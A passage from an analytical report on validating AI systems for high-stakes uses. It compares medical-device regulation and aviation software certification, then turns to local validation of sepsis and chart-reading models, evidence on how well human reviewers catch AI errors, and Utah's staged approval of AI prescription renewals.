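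The analogy with doctors also raises a legal issue, because in the US the states license doctors while the FDA regulates devices. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question the FDA's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties.

The Chamber supports the grid as a way to think about risk but not as a new classification system. It worries that a small change in how a company describes its product could greatly change the evidence required, encouraging companies to design around the boundaries. It also opposes treating software for patients as riskier by default, arguing that a tool that prepares a patient for a future appointment is very different from one that tells her to change her medication now. That is true, but the FDA's concern about patients still applies to the second tool. The agency could assume that patients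 can't check an output unless a company proves otherwise.

Healthcare providers were more concerned with who is responsible. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that provider groups want the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, because their makers are best equipped to evaluate them. This argument puts the burden of proof on the party with the most information, and it is strongest for faults in the device itself. A developer knows less about how a particular hospital's staff will use its product, so the hospital can't leave all the testing to the developer. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors should make sure their products keep working, and that hospitals should vet them and use them responsibly.

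The most consequential question may be whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before sale in return for more monitoring afterwards. Innolitics has lobbied for this since 2024 and calls it better for both industry and the agency. Lenz says the FDA has suggested similar trades before but, in her experience, has been reluctant to make them. Owens welcomed the attention to monitoring because she thinks current standards are too loose. Loose standards would justify more monitoring, but not necessarily less testing before sale.

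The harm from the trade depends on how many people a device reaches before anyone notices a fault. Suppose a device gives 50,000 answers a month, 1 percent of them contain a critical error, and clinicians review a random 200. In the first month, the reviewers would expect to find about 2 critical errors, while patients would have received about 500. That might be acceptable for advice about a rash, where most mistakes are easy to correct. It would be much harder to justify for advice about insulin or chest pain, where some patients could die before the review was finished.

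## What aviation asks when testing cannot reach the required safety

Relying on user reports to find faults is even worse for flight software than for medical software, because the first sign of a fault may be a plane crash. Testing beforehand can't rule out such faults either, because it would take billions of hours. Aviation authorities therefore also ask for evidence of how people specified, wrote and checked the software.

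### From the effect of a failure to the software level

The applicant, usually the manufacturer, lists the ways each function of the aircraft could fail and works out what each failure would do to the people on board. The effect determines the class of the failure, and the class determines how rare the failure has to be. These are the usual figures for large aircraft:

| Class | Typical effect | Highest acceptable rate | Software level |
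|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | The aircraft crashes, usually with many deaths | 1 in a billion flight hours | A |
| Hazardous | A few people die or are badly hurt, or the crew can barely cope | 1 in 10 million | B |
| Major | The crew has much more to do, and some people may be hurt | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Minor | The crew has slightly more to do | 1 in 1,000 (a guide only) | D |
| No safety effect | A reading light goes out | None | E |

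Engineers then work out which combinations of faults could cause each failure. They can estimate failure rates for most hardware, because people have measured how often pumps and sensors break. Software fails when it meets a situation that its programmers handled wrongly, not because it wears out, and nobody can measure the rate of undiscovered mistakes. Software therefore gets a level instead of a failure rate. The level is based on the worst failure the software could cause, and it determines how much work the applicant has to show.

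If the applicant puts a failure in too mild a severity class, as Boeing did with flight-control software on the 737 MAX, the software gets less scrutiny than it needs.

### What DO-178C requires

DO-178C is the software standard that both the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accept. It sets 71 objectives for level A, 69 for B, 62 for C, 26 for D and none for E.

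Many of the objectives concern tracing. At level A, the applicant has to trace each system requirement down through two layers of software requirements to the source code, and trace all of the code back up to the requirements (Zietsman, 2026, *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*). Code that no requirement calls for counts against the applicant even if it works.

The applicant also writes tests from the requirements and measures how much of the code they exercise, a measure engineers call structural coverage. In an invented example, software may open an engine's thrust reverser, which slows an aircraft after landing, only if the pilot has pulled the lever and at least one of the two main wheels is on the ground. In code, the rule is lever AND (left wheel OR right wheel).

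| Test | Lever pulled | Left wheel down | Right wheel down | Reverser should |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Open |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | Stay shut |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | Stay shut |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Open |

Level C requires the tests to run every statement, which test 1 may do alone. Level B also requires every decision to go both ways, so tests 1 and 2 are enough. If a programmer had mistakenly typed the left wheel twice, both tests would still pass. Level A requires the tests to show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the lever, tests 1 and 3 only in the left wheel, and tests 3 and 4 only in the right wheel. Test 4 would expose the typing mistake.

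Even this is not exhaustive. Suppose the programmer put the brackets in the wrong place and wrote (lever AND left wheel) OR right wheel. All four tests would pass, and they would meet the level A coverage rule for the faulty code too. But the reverser would open whenever the right wheel touched down, even if the pilot had not pulled the lever. Testing all eight combinations would catch the mistake. But a decision with 20 conditions has more than a million combinations, and the level A rule can be met with as few as 21 tests.

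A reviewer might notice the brackets, which is one reason for requiring independent verification. At level A, someone other than the author has to verify the work for 30 of the 71 objectives. At level C, five objectives require this.

### What this evidence supports

Meeting DO-178C's level A objectives is good evidence that software does what its requirements describe. It doesn't establish a failure rate, and DO-178C warns engineers not to treat a software level as a failure rate.

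The requirements can also be wrong. In 1993 an Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in rain and wind, and its right wheels touched down first. Its software held back the thrust reversers and wing spoilers for about nine seconds, until it detected that both sides had landed. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway and two people died, although the software had worked as specified.

The best evidence for the whole approach is aviation's safety record. *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes regulating advanced AI in a similar way, notes that US commercial aviation had seen only two deaths since 2010, with more than 10 million flights a year. A collision over Washington in January 2025 killed 67 people, but the record is still very good.

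The flight record is less informative about software than it looks. If those flights averaged two hours, they came to about 280 million hours by 2024. Even if software had caused no fatal accidents in that time, the upper bound on its rate of fatal accidents would be about 1 in 93 million hours, ten times the target rate for a single catastrophic failure. Pilots, mechanics, air traffic controllers and backup systems are also responsible for much of the safety record.

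The case for DO-178C therefore rests partly on a reviewer being able to read a requirement, read the few lines of code that implement it, and judge whether they match.

### Why a neural network does not fit

Nobody can do this for a neural network. Training on examples sets the thousands or billions of numbers, called weights, that determine the network's behaviour. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that the weights are hard to trace to requirements because people can't interpret them. Often the requirements are also incomplete. For example, developers train a network to recognise runways because nobody can write down which patterns of pixels are a runway.

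Structural coverage also stops being useful for neural networks. The code that runs a network mostly multiplies and adds, in much the same way for every input, so a single test can achieve 100 percent coverage. Replacing the trained weights with random numbers would make the network useless but leave coverage at 100 percent.

Zietsman attributes the breakdown largely to non-determinism in AI systems, where the same input can produce different outputs. Many language models behave this way, but a fixed network in an aircraft can give the same answer every time. The missing specification seems the more basic problem, because it would still be missing if the randomness were removed.

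### Learning assurance and the new standards

EASA's main replacement is learning assurance. This is planned, systematic work to give adequate confidence that the developer has found and corrected the errors in a learning process, and that the trained system performs as required on new or slightly altered inputs.

For a runway detector, the developer would first define the operating conditions, such as the types of runway, weather, light and camera. It would collect pictures that cover those conditions, check the labels and set some pictures aside for testing. After training, it would measure the detector's performance on the pictures it set aside, estimate how much worse the detector could do on others, and test how small disturbances affect it. It would then show that the version on the aircraft's computer behaves like the one it trained. It would also keep records of which data and training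 run produced each version.

This is sensible, but much of it is statistical evidence with the usual limits. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) adds that EASA has set objectives, but there are no regulatory guidelines on the tools and methods for meeting them.

Regulators seem aware of the limits. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA said it would initially accept no learned components at levels A or B. The draft standard *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), from the industry bodies SAE International and EUROCAE, also goes no higher than level C. It covers only supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and doesn't allow the model to keep learning in service.

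Level C is roughly where testing becomes feasible. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 100,000 hours takes about 300,000 hours without a failure, which 100 simulators could complete in four months. The same simulators would need 34 years to show that a system meets level B's target. So learning assurance has not yet solved the problem of failures too rare to test for. These early rules mostly keep learned components out of functions where failures must be that rare.

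The rules are also late. EASA published its first proposal for AI in aviation in November 2025, covering systems that assist people or work with them. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that comments had closed in March and that EASA had not yet responded to them. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) released draft guidance on operations with no person present and on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

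The SAE and EUROCAE committee received about 1,800 comments in a ballot that ended in April 2025. It then aimed to publish the standard in June 2026 but missed that date. In late October, the committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still listed the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. Three supporting documents are due in June 2027.

The FAA has issued no detailed rules. Its 2024 roadmap favours relying on existing procedures where they work, starting with uses where mistakes matter little, and approving fixed models before ones that keep learning. One early project is a neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. The network is at level D, and the FAA and Collins have agreed on how Collins can show that it complies. Bezzecchi and colleagues call the project a valuable pathfinder, though one of them works for Collins. The project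 provides little evidence about more dangerous uses, because a pilot can ignore a poor recommendation.

The FAA is also concerned that the draft standard emphasises how developers build a model over how the finished model performs. It wants evidence about the model itself, including its expected error, its sensitivity to small changes in input and how well the data cover the conditions of use. This criticism seems fair. A careful process is good evidence when reviewers can see how each step leads to the next, but a carefully trained network can still learn the wrong thing.

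### What researchers proved about ACAS Xu

Mathematical proof can sometimes go further than testing. ACAS X is a family of systems that warn of possible collisions and advise how to avoid them. ACAS Xu, the drone version, looks up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes. That is a lot for an aircraft's computer, so researchers trained 45 small neural networks to approximate the table in less than 3 megabytes.

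In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues used a program called Reluplex to check ten properties of these networks. Reluplex treats a network as a set of mathematical constraints and searches a chosen range of inputs for any that violate the property. If it shows that none exists, it has proved the property for every input in that range, which no number of tests could do.

One property was that the networks never report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Reluplex proved this for all 42 networks to which the property applied, but only for aircraft 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within about 3.4 degrees of straight ahead, and flying almost directly towards the drone, with both travelling fast. The networks accept distances up to about 60,000 feet, so the proof covers half a percent of that range. It also doesn't show that the networks advise turning in the right direction.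 For some other properties, Reluplex found violations or ran out of time.

The proofs cover single pieces of advice and don't show whether a drone that follows a series of them will avoid a collision. They assume exact arithmetic, while an aircraft's computer rounds its numbers. They also don't cover faulty sensors or mistakes in the original table.

Katz and colleagues proved much less about ACAS Xu than Zietsman describes. Zietsman says the network was formally verified to match the table across the entire input space, but a network that only approximates a table can't be expected to match it everywhere. Zietsman is right, though, that even a perfect match would be only as good as the table's assumptions, such as those about how the other aircraft will behave.

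### Enclosing the learned part in a monitor

Another approach is to let the network make mistakes but stop them from causing a crash. Suppose a network lands a drone using a camera. A separate monitoring program checks the drone's position by satellite navigation and, if the drone strays more than 20 metres from its path, takes over and makes it climb away. The monitor needs only a few rules, so engineers can build it to level A under DO-178C without needing to know why the network makes mistakes.

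If the network strayed once in 1,000 hours and the monitor failed on one in a million of those occasions, the drone would be in danger once in a billion hours. Both figures are invented, and the calculation assumes the failures are independent. Fog that blocks the camera's view should not affect satellite navigation, but a wrong map could cause both the network and the monitor to fail.

The monitor also has to detect danger while there is still time to act, and a safe action must be available. A landing drone can usually climb away safely, but climbing may be unsafe when another aircraft is above, so collision avoidance is much harder to protect with a monitor. A 2021 design by Damour and colleagues, which Zietsman cites, therefore keeps parts of the original table as a safety net for the ACAS Xu networks.

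Some monitors check whether an input resembles the training data, a method that EASA and Daedalean's *CoDANN II* considers for detecting other aircraft. This is useful but weaker than checking the drone's position, because the monitor has its own error rate, which somebody has to measure. EASA has refused to lower a learned component's level simply because it is part of a larger system, so an applicant can't assume that adding a monitor will reduce the work required on the network.

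### How much of this carries over to language models

Proofs like those for the ACAS Xu networks don't carry over to the tribunal's summaries. Each network has five numerical inputs and about 300 internal units, and researchers could state the properties they wanted to prove as inequalities. A medical file can contain almost anything, and nobody can write an inequality that means "leaves out nothing important".

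The new aviation rules will not help much either. EASA's proposal leaves generative AI for later, according to Aerospace Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*. The draft SAE and EUROCAE standard excludes the reinforcement learning that developers commonly use to train language models. Learning assurance also requires detailed records of the training data, which the tribunal's contractor probably can't get from its supplier.

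The tribunal can still use aviation's classification of failures by severity. A wrong appointment date might be minor and a missing consultant's letter major, while a fault that drops every second page from every file would be far worse. Testing can verify the 1 percent limit, so the tribunal doesn't need process evidence instead. But the test results would not reveal a fault that begins after the test and affects every file at once.

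A simple monitor would help with faults of this kind. It could count the pages the system had read, check that they carried the claimant's name and date of birth, and send the file to a human reader if anything was wrong. Unlike an aircraft, the tribunal can nearly always stop and have a person read the file. The monitor could not detect when a summary had left out something important from a page the system had read, so the contractor would still have to measure omissions.

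Tracing could also work for the contractor's instructions to the model, because they are short enough to read. Each instruction should serve a stated requirement, such as reporting every hospital stay, and each requirement should have test files. This would reveal untested requirements, but only the test results would show whether the model followed the instructions.

EASA (2026) says that an AI tool an aviation organisation uses in its own work may need no formal qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its outputs. It says a tool that people rely on for safety without such checks should have to qualify at a level that matches the risk. EASA also warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and the same warning applies to tribunal members who may never open the file.

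### Should deployers have to keep proving validity?

Zietsman wants to apply aviation's rules to the documents that direct AI systems, such as a language model's standing instructions. Their text is fixed even when the model's behaviour varies. Each document would have to link its claims to evidence, define what counts as proof and state when it expires.

Zietsman takes the argument about the burden of proof from DO-330, the standard for software tools that engineers use in certification. If neither the tool nor its use has changed, its approval carries over. If the environment it runs in changes, the applicant has to show that the new environment is equivalent to the old one. If the tool itself changes, the applicant has to work out which parts of the approval still hold and renew the rest. Zietsman concludes that deployers of high-stakes AI should likewise have to show that their earlier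 evidence still applies.

Zietsman says DO-330 makes invalidation the default, which is a little too strong, because reusing an unchanged tool needs no new proof. But the conclusion seems right, because the contractor, unlike a claimant, knows when it has changed its model or instructions.

The paper's data add little support. Zietsman used seven principles to score 34 documents that direct AI systems, and 32 scored below the pass mark of 3.5 out of 7. None of the documents stated when it should expire. But Zietsman designed the scoring, AI models applied it, and Zietsman acknowledges that the method is circular. With an earlier set of five principles and a pass mark of 2.5, 37 percent of documents failed. The share rose to 94 percent partly because every document scored zero on one of the added principles while the pass mark increased. Zietsman also has no data on whether systems with low-scoring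 documents fail more often. The tribunal could adopt the rule about the burden of proof without relying on the scores.

### Can regulators certify a general model like an aircraft?

*Certified Safe* proposes applying the FAA's procedure for approving aircraft designs to the most capable general-purpose models. A developer would need permission before training a model with more than a set amount of computing. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release, and the developer would plan experiments to show that the model met each one. The developer would run the experiments after training, and if the model passed, the regulator would set conditions for its use.

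The order is good because it stops either side from choosing the requirements after seeing the results, but the requirements are hard to write. Engineers can list what happens when brakes fail because they know what brakes are for. A general model may write a birthday poem or summarise a medical file, so the same mistake could be harmless or leave someone without an income. The proposal names writing a complete list of requirements and finding reliable experiments to demonstrate them as two of its five main challenges. An aircraft's certificate is valuable largely because engineers have already done both.

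A regulator could still refuse permission while those problems remain unsolved, as EASA initially did for learned components at levels A and B. Refusal also delays useful systems, so it would be easier to defend for a model that could plausibly cause a catastrophe than for one whose likely mistakes are minor. The tribunal's contractor would still have to test its own summaries even if it licensed a certified model.

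## Testing at the place of use, with the people who will use it

Suppose the contractor's system has passed a large, well-run test on an insurer's medical files. The tribunal still doesn't know the system's error rate on its own files. The tribunal's claimants may have more conditions each, so a summary could omit more. Its files may be scanned faxes, while the insurer's were typed reports. The insurer's staff may also have opened the file for every large claim, while tribunal members might decide from the summary alone. Any of these differences could change how often the same system makes errors or how much harm those errors do.

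### The same tool with a different base rate

A tool can also become less useful when the base rate changes, even if its sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The base rate is the share of cases that have whatever the tool looks for. Suppose a second AI model checks the summaries for critical omissions. It flags 90 percent of the summaries that have one (its sensitivity) and passes 95 percent of those that don't (its specificity). The table shows the results for 10,000 summaries.

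| | 1 summary in 10 has an omission | 1 summary in 100 has an omission |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries with an omission | 1,000 | 100 |
| Correctly flagged | 900 | 90 |
| Wrongly flagged | 450 | 495 |
| Share of flags that are right | 67% | 15% |

A tester can accidentally produce the results in the first column by planting omissions in many of the test files so that there are enough to count. In daily use, where omissions are rarer, about 85 percent of the flags would be false alarms, and members might stop looking into them. Unflagged summaries would be more reliable than in the test, however, with an omission in only about one in 940, compared with one in 87.

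Medical researchers face the same problem. *Diagnostic potential of extended inflammation parameters for sepsis identification* describes a blood-test model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In the study's data, 34 percent of patients had sepsis, whereas the realistic figure among emergency patients with a suspected infection is 5 to 15 percent. The researchers warn that hospitals can't use the model's probabilities or cut-offs without recalibrating it.

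### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known failure of this kind also concerns sepsis. Epic Systems, whose software 56 percent of US hospitals and health systems used in 2021, offered them a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic built the model from about 405,000 patient encounters. Those encounters took place at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation.

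Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model. AUROC is the chance that the model scores a random patient with sepsis higher than a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss.

Researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 stays in their own hospital in 2018 and 2019. They used a definition of sepsis close to the official US ones and excluded scores that came after a clinician had acted. In 2021 they reported an AUROC of 0.63. *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought*, from NHLBI, the US research institute that supported the study, reports that sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays and that the model missed 1,709 of them (67 percent). It missed these cases although it sent alerts for 18 percent of all patients, and only 12 percent of the alerts were right.

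The two sets of figures differ largely because Epic defined sepsis differently. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had recognised, at the time they recognised it, when a warning is least useful. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was not the one that matters to patients.

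Epic replied that a higher alert threshold would suit doctors and nurses because it would reduce false alarms. That is true, but a higher threshold would also have missed more cases, and it would not have changed the AUROC, which is calculated across all thresholds.

One hospital's result is also weak evidence about the others. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined three studies of the model and found an average AUROC of 0.65. One of those studies covered nine hospitals, where the AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the model did worse where sepsis, multiple illnesses and cancer were more common. The model could therefore perform below its average at a hospital with many very ill patients.

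Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using data from their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems. The second version beat the first at every site, and the results broadly matched Epic's figures of 0.83 to 0.86.

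| Health system | Patients with sepsis | AUROC | Score that catches 60% of cases | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

Even this better model needs local testing. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60 percent of its sepsis cases. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC, but a smaller share of its alerts were right than in Oregon, because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth.

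The percentages also exclude patients who developed sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available, because Epic advises hospitals to disregard those early scores. At Michigan this removed 30 percent of the sepsis cases. A threshold that catches 60 percent of the remaining cases therefore catches only about 42 percent of all cases. The speed of blood testing varies by hospital, so a developer's figure cannot account for it.

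All four health systems had adjusted the model to their own patients, so the study can't show how well it works without that step. By August 2025, organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version, but more than 100 organisations still used the original.

### A chart-reading tool that did worse on live notes

Language models can lose accuracy in the same way. Some cancer drugs cause the immune system to attack healthy organs, and doctors often record this only in their written notes. *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of a system that searches the notes for six of these side effects, a task fairly close to the tribunal's.

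One of the system's tasks was to report whether the doctor had attributed the problem to the drug. On 263 past notes, its F1 score was 0.92 for current problems and 0.94 for past ones. F1 counts both misses and false alarms, and 1 is perfect. The researchers then ran the system silently for three months on 884 new notes, and the score for this task fell to 0.77. They attribute the lower results to changes in how staff wrote notes and in the mix of patients. The system used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025. A current model would probably score higher on both sets, and its score might drop less on the new notes, but only a test on new notes could show that.

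A chatbot's accuracy can also depend on the form of the question. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) tested a chatbot that the company Nava built for caseworkers who help people claim food benefits. It answered 85 percent of multiple-choice questions correctly, but only 76 percent when the same questions were open-ended. Clients ask caseworkers open-ended questions, so the second test is closer to actual use.

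### Local validation at the tribunal

Local validation means testing a system on the institution's own cases, with its own staff and settings. The tribunal would begin with a random sample of appeals it has already decided, large enough to test its 1 percent limit. The sample has to include files that clerks would normally put aside as illegible. Even before testing the system, the tribunal might find from the sample that a quarter of its files are partly handwritten, whereas the insurer had almost none.

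The contractor then freezes the configuration, including any documents the system consults, such as a guide to medical abbreviations. If the developer updated the model halfway through the test, the result would average the performance of two different systems. The contractor may also discover at this step that it can't freeze the system. If its supplier replaces the model without notice, the contractor can't promise that the tribunal will get the version it tested.

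Next, the tribunal's own readers list the required facts. Their lists may differ from the insurer's, just as Michigan's definition of sepsis differed from Epic's. For example, an insurer's reader may have thought it trivial that a claimant has to rest after walking 200 metres, and so counted no error when a summary left it out, but that fact could decide the appeal before the tribunal.

The tribunal should then break down the results by characteristics such as type of record, medical condition, language and length of file. It should check long and complicated files especially closely. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) examined language models on case notes from a large Canadian child welfare agency. The models could follow the themes of a case but could not correctly identify which notes were relevant to the family's goals, especially in complex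 cases. If the tribunal's system had the same weakness, its summaries would be worst for the claimants with the most evidence.

The last step is shadow running on live appeals, which the FDA calls shadow deployment. Live files arrive in pieces, so a shadow run might reveal failures that no test on complete, closed files would show. For example, a tenth of claimants might send a medical report after the system has written its summary. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* recommends using this stage to record missing data, delays and how often patients fall outside the group the model was built for.

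Shadow running also lets the tribunal check for omissions with little extra work. Members go on reading the files and writing reasons for their decisions, so a clerk can check whether each medical fact in those reasons also appears in the summary. This won't find evidence that both the member and the system overlooked, so readers still have to go through a sample of files in full.

*Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a similar use of a shadow run by British hospital staff. They hid a chest X-ray system's output from clinicians, then used the results to choose the system's settings and prepare its safety documents. But *Clinical AI Beyond Development* cites a review that found no formal guidance on such silent trials in healthcare and wide variation in how researchers report them. A contractor that mentions a shadow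 run should therefore say how many cases it covered, who checked the output, and what they checked it against.

The best time to test is before anyone depends on the AI. Wong and colleagues would have liked to run both sepsis models silently, but the hospitals already relied on the alerts to care for patients.

### Staff who use AI advice

Members never see the summaries during a shadow run, so the run can't show what they will do with them. The evidence is mixed at best for the claim, often made by contractors, that remaining errors don't matter much because a person reviews the output.

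In 2024, 16 primary care clinics in Kenya used a language model in their ordinary work to comment on clinicians' notes. Physicians later reviewed 1,469 of the records for *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*. The model had given actively harmful advice in 115 cases, and 67 of these recommendations appeared in the final notes, so the clinicians had kept out only 48, or 42 percent. The model also fully removed a risk in the clinician's own first notes in 118 cases. According to *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026), a follow-up found that none of the harmful advice had injured a patient. The tool may well have done more good than harm, but the clinicians did not reliably catch its mistakes.

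Gosciak and colleagues measured the effect of wrong advice in a randomised experiment. They gave 125 caseworkers in Los Angeles 45 difficult questions about food benefits. Some caseworkers answered alone, and the others saw chatbot suggestions that the researchers had deliberately made right or wrong. The table covers the 35 questions for which some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion.

| Questions | Correct without AI | Correct after right advice | Correct after wrong advice |
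|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75% | 85% | 30% |
| Medium | 54% | 79% | 22% |
| Hard | 22% | 68% | 13% |
| All 35 | 38% | 73% | 19% |

Wrong advice did the most damage on the easy questions, although there were only four of them. Caseworkers also rejected a lot of good advice. Across the whole test, those whose chatbot was right at least 96 percent of the time scored 76 percent, compared with 49 percent for caseworkers without a chatbot. They would have scored about 20 points higher if they had copied every answer. Caseworkers could not tell good chatbots from bad ones, and their estimates of their chatbot's accuracy had almost no correlation with its actual accuracy (0.04).

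Experience may help people catch wrong AI suggestions, but not enough. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 80 to 20 percent among the least experienced radiologists and from 82 to 46 percent among the most experienced. The suggestions were wrong in 12 of the last 40 cases, which is probably more often than a hospital would accept from a real product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but with a good system trust would build for much longer before the first serious mistake.

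People using AI sometimes do worse than either the AI alone or people without it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical problems. The language models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases. People who consulted the same models named one in less than 34.5 percent of cases, and people who used a search engine or their own knowledge did better. Users of the models often left out important symptoms and didn't always adopt correct suggestions.

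The participants were members of the public using models from 2024, so the result doesn't carry over directly to trained staff. But Bean and colleagues cite two studies in which AI helped doctors little or not at all, and the doctors who used it did worse than the AI alone.

Some evidence counts against the worry about over-reliance. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics that looked for signs that doctors had copied AI material into their notes, and found none. A statistical classifier could hardly distinguish notes by doctors who had the chatbot's help from notes by those who did not. This suggests that doctors were not copying wholesale, but it is weaker evidence about whether they notice wrong advice, because the comparison covered all the notes and not just those where the chatbot had made a mistake.

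Agreement among reviewers is not good evidence of careful review either. In a further experiment by Gallifant and colleagues, 17 research staff labelled clinical notes with and without the AI system. With it, their median time per note fell from 428 seconds to 242, and they got slightly more notes completely right. Their agreement on the severity of current side effects was between 0.22 and 0.51 without the system and more than 0.8 with it, on a scale where 1 is perfect. But their accuracy in grading severity did not clearly improve. The most likely explanation is that they were all following the same suggestions, including the wrong ones.

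Staff may also use a tool less than an experiment suggests. *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, Nava's own report by Chen, Esposito and colleagues, estimates that the chatbot improves accuracy by 40 percent. But in a 14-week pilot, only about 65 percent of caseworkers with access used it. They sent an average of 14 prompts each, roughly one a week, and use declined over time. A tribunal that expects a saving on every file might therefore not get it.

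### What has to support the claim that "a human reviews it"

Human review is a safeguard only to the extent that reviewers catch errors, and the tribunal can measure this. Suppose 3 percent of summaries contain a critical error. If members caught 42 percent of the errors, as the Kenyan clinicians did, about 1.7 percent of summaries would still have one. To meet the 1 percent limit, members would have to catch two-thirds. They would also have to avoid adding errors. If they caught 42 percent but introduced a critical error into 1 in 100 of the good summaries, the total would be 2.7 percent, only slightly lower than without review.

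*CardioBench* (2026), a test of language models on heart patients' records, recommends measuring how clinicians and models perform together, including the time saved and the errors caught. The tribunal could do this with past appeals. It would randomly assign some members to work from the file alone and others from the file and the summary, then score both groups and the unreviewed summaries against the same answers. Some of the summaries should contain critical errors that the system made during local validation, since these are more realistic than invented ones.

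Test conditions have to match ordinary work. If members will have five minutes per summary, they should have five minutes in the test. Errors should also be fairly rare, because people who find one in every third summary will look harder than usual. This makes the test expensive, since 100 errors at a rate of 3 percent would take more than 3,000 summaries. The tribunal could use a higher rate to save money, but should then treat the result as optimistic. If members caught 60 of 100 errors, the tribunal could be 95 percent confident only that they catch more than about 51 percent.

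The number of corrections in daily use can't replace this test. If members change 2 percent of summaries, the system may be very good, or the members may be approving summaries without checking them. The tribunal can learn more by recording how often members open the file and how long they spend on it. A member who never opens the file can discover an omission only from something the claimant says.

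Members also need the time and authority to reject a summary and read the file instead. If the tribunal has already cut their reading hours to pay for the system, they may have neither. At Michigan's unemployment agency, nearly half of the fraud findings were wrong even when staff had helped to make them.

Until the tribunal has measured how many errors its members catch, it should assume they catch none, so the summaries have to meet the 1 percent limit before review.

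## Accepting in stages and proving it again after changes

In staged acceptance, an institution grants limited permission first and uses the results to decide what to permit next. A contractor whose system has passed its tests will want permission to summarise every file for the length of the contract. The tribunal can instead permit it to summarise only typed files for three months, with members still reading each file. This approach suits AI because some evidence exists only once people use a system, and because withholding the next stage is easier than cancelling a whole contract.

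### Utah's AI prescription renewals

Since January 2026, patients in Utah have been able to ask an AI system from the company Doctronic to renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. State law normally reserves renewals for licensed professionals, but Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and the relevant regulator can agree to waive a rule for one company for a limited time. The system covers about 190 common drugs. It may not start a patient on a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. It checks the patient's identity, a photograph of the old prescription and a national pharmacy database, then asks about side effects, other drugs and recent illness. If a case looks complicated, it passes the patient to a physician.

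In the contract, Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), Doctronic cited as evidence a study of 500 urgent-care consultations. Its AI agreed with the clinician on the main diagnosis in 81 percent of cases and on the treatment plan in 99.2 percent. Doctronic's two founders co-wrote the study. The larger problem is that the study tested a different context of use. Urgent care mostly involves working out what is wrong with a new patient, while safely renewing a prescription depends on noticing that a patient who seems stable has started a second drug or missed a blood test.

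The state therefore accepted the system with little evidence about renewals and arranged to collect more under supervision.

| Phase | Renewals | Review by physicians |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 patients | Every case, before the prescription reaches the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 patients | Every case, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5 to 10 percent of cases each month |

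Phase one is well designed, because the physician's check protects the patient and also produces a test result. But 250 cases is a small test. Even if physicians agreed with every renewal, the upper bound on the rate of disagreement would be 1.2 percent. The contract also lists what Doctronic has to measure, including how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no pass mark.

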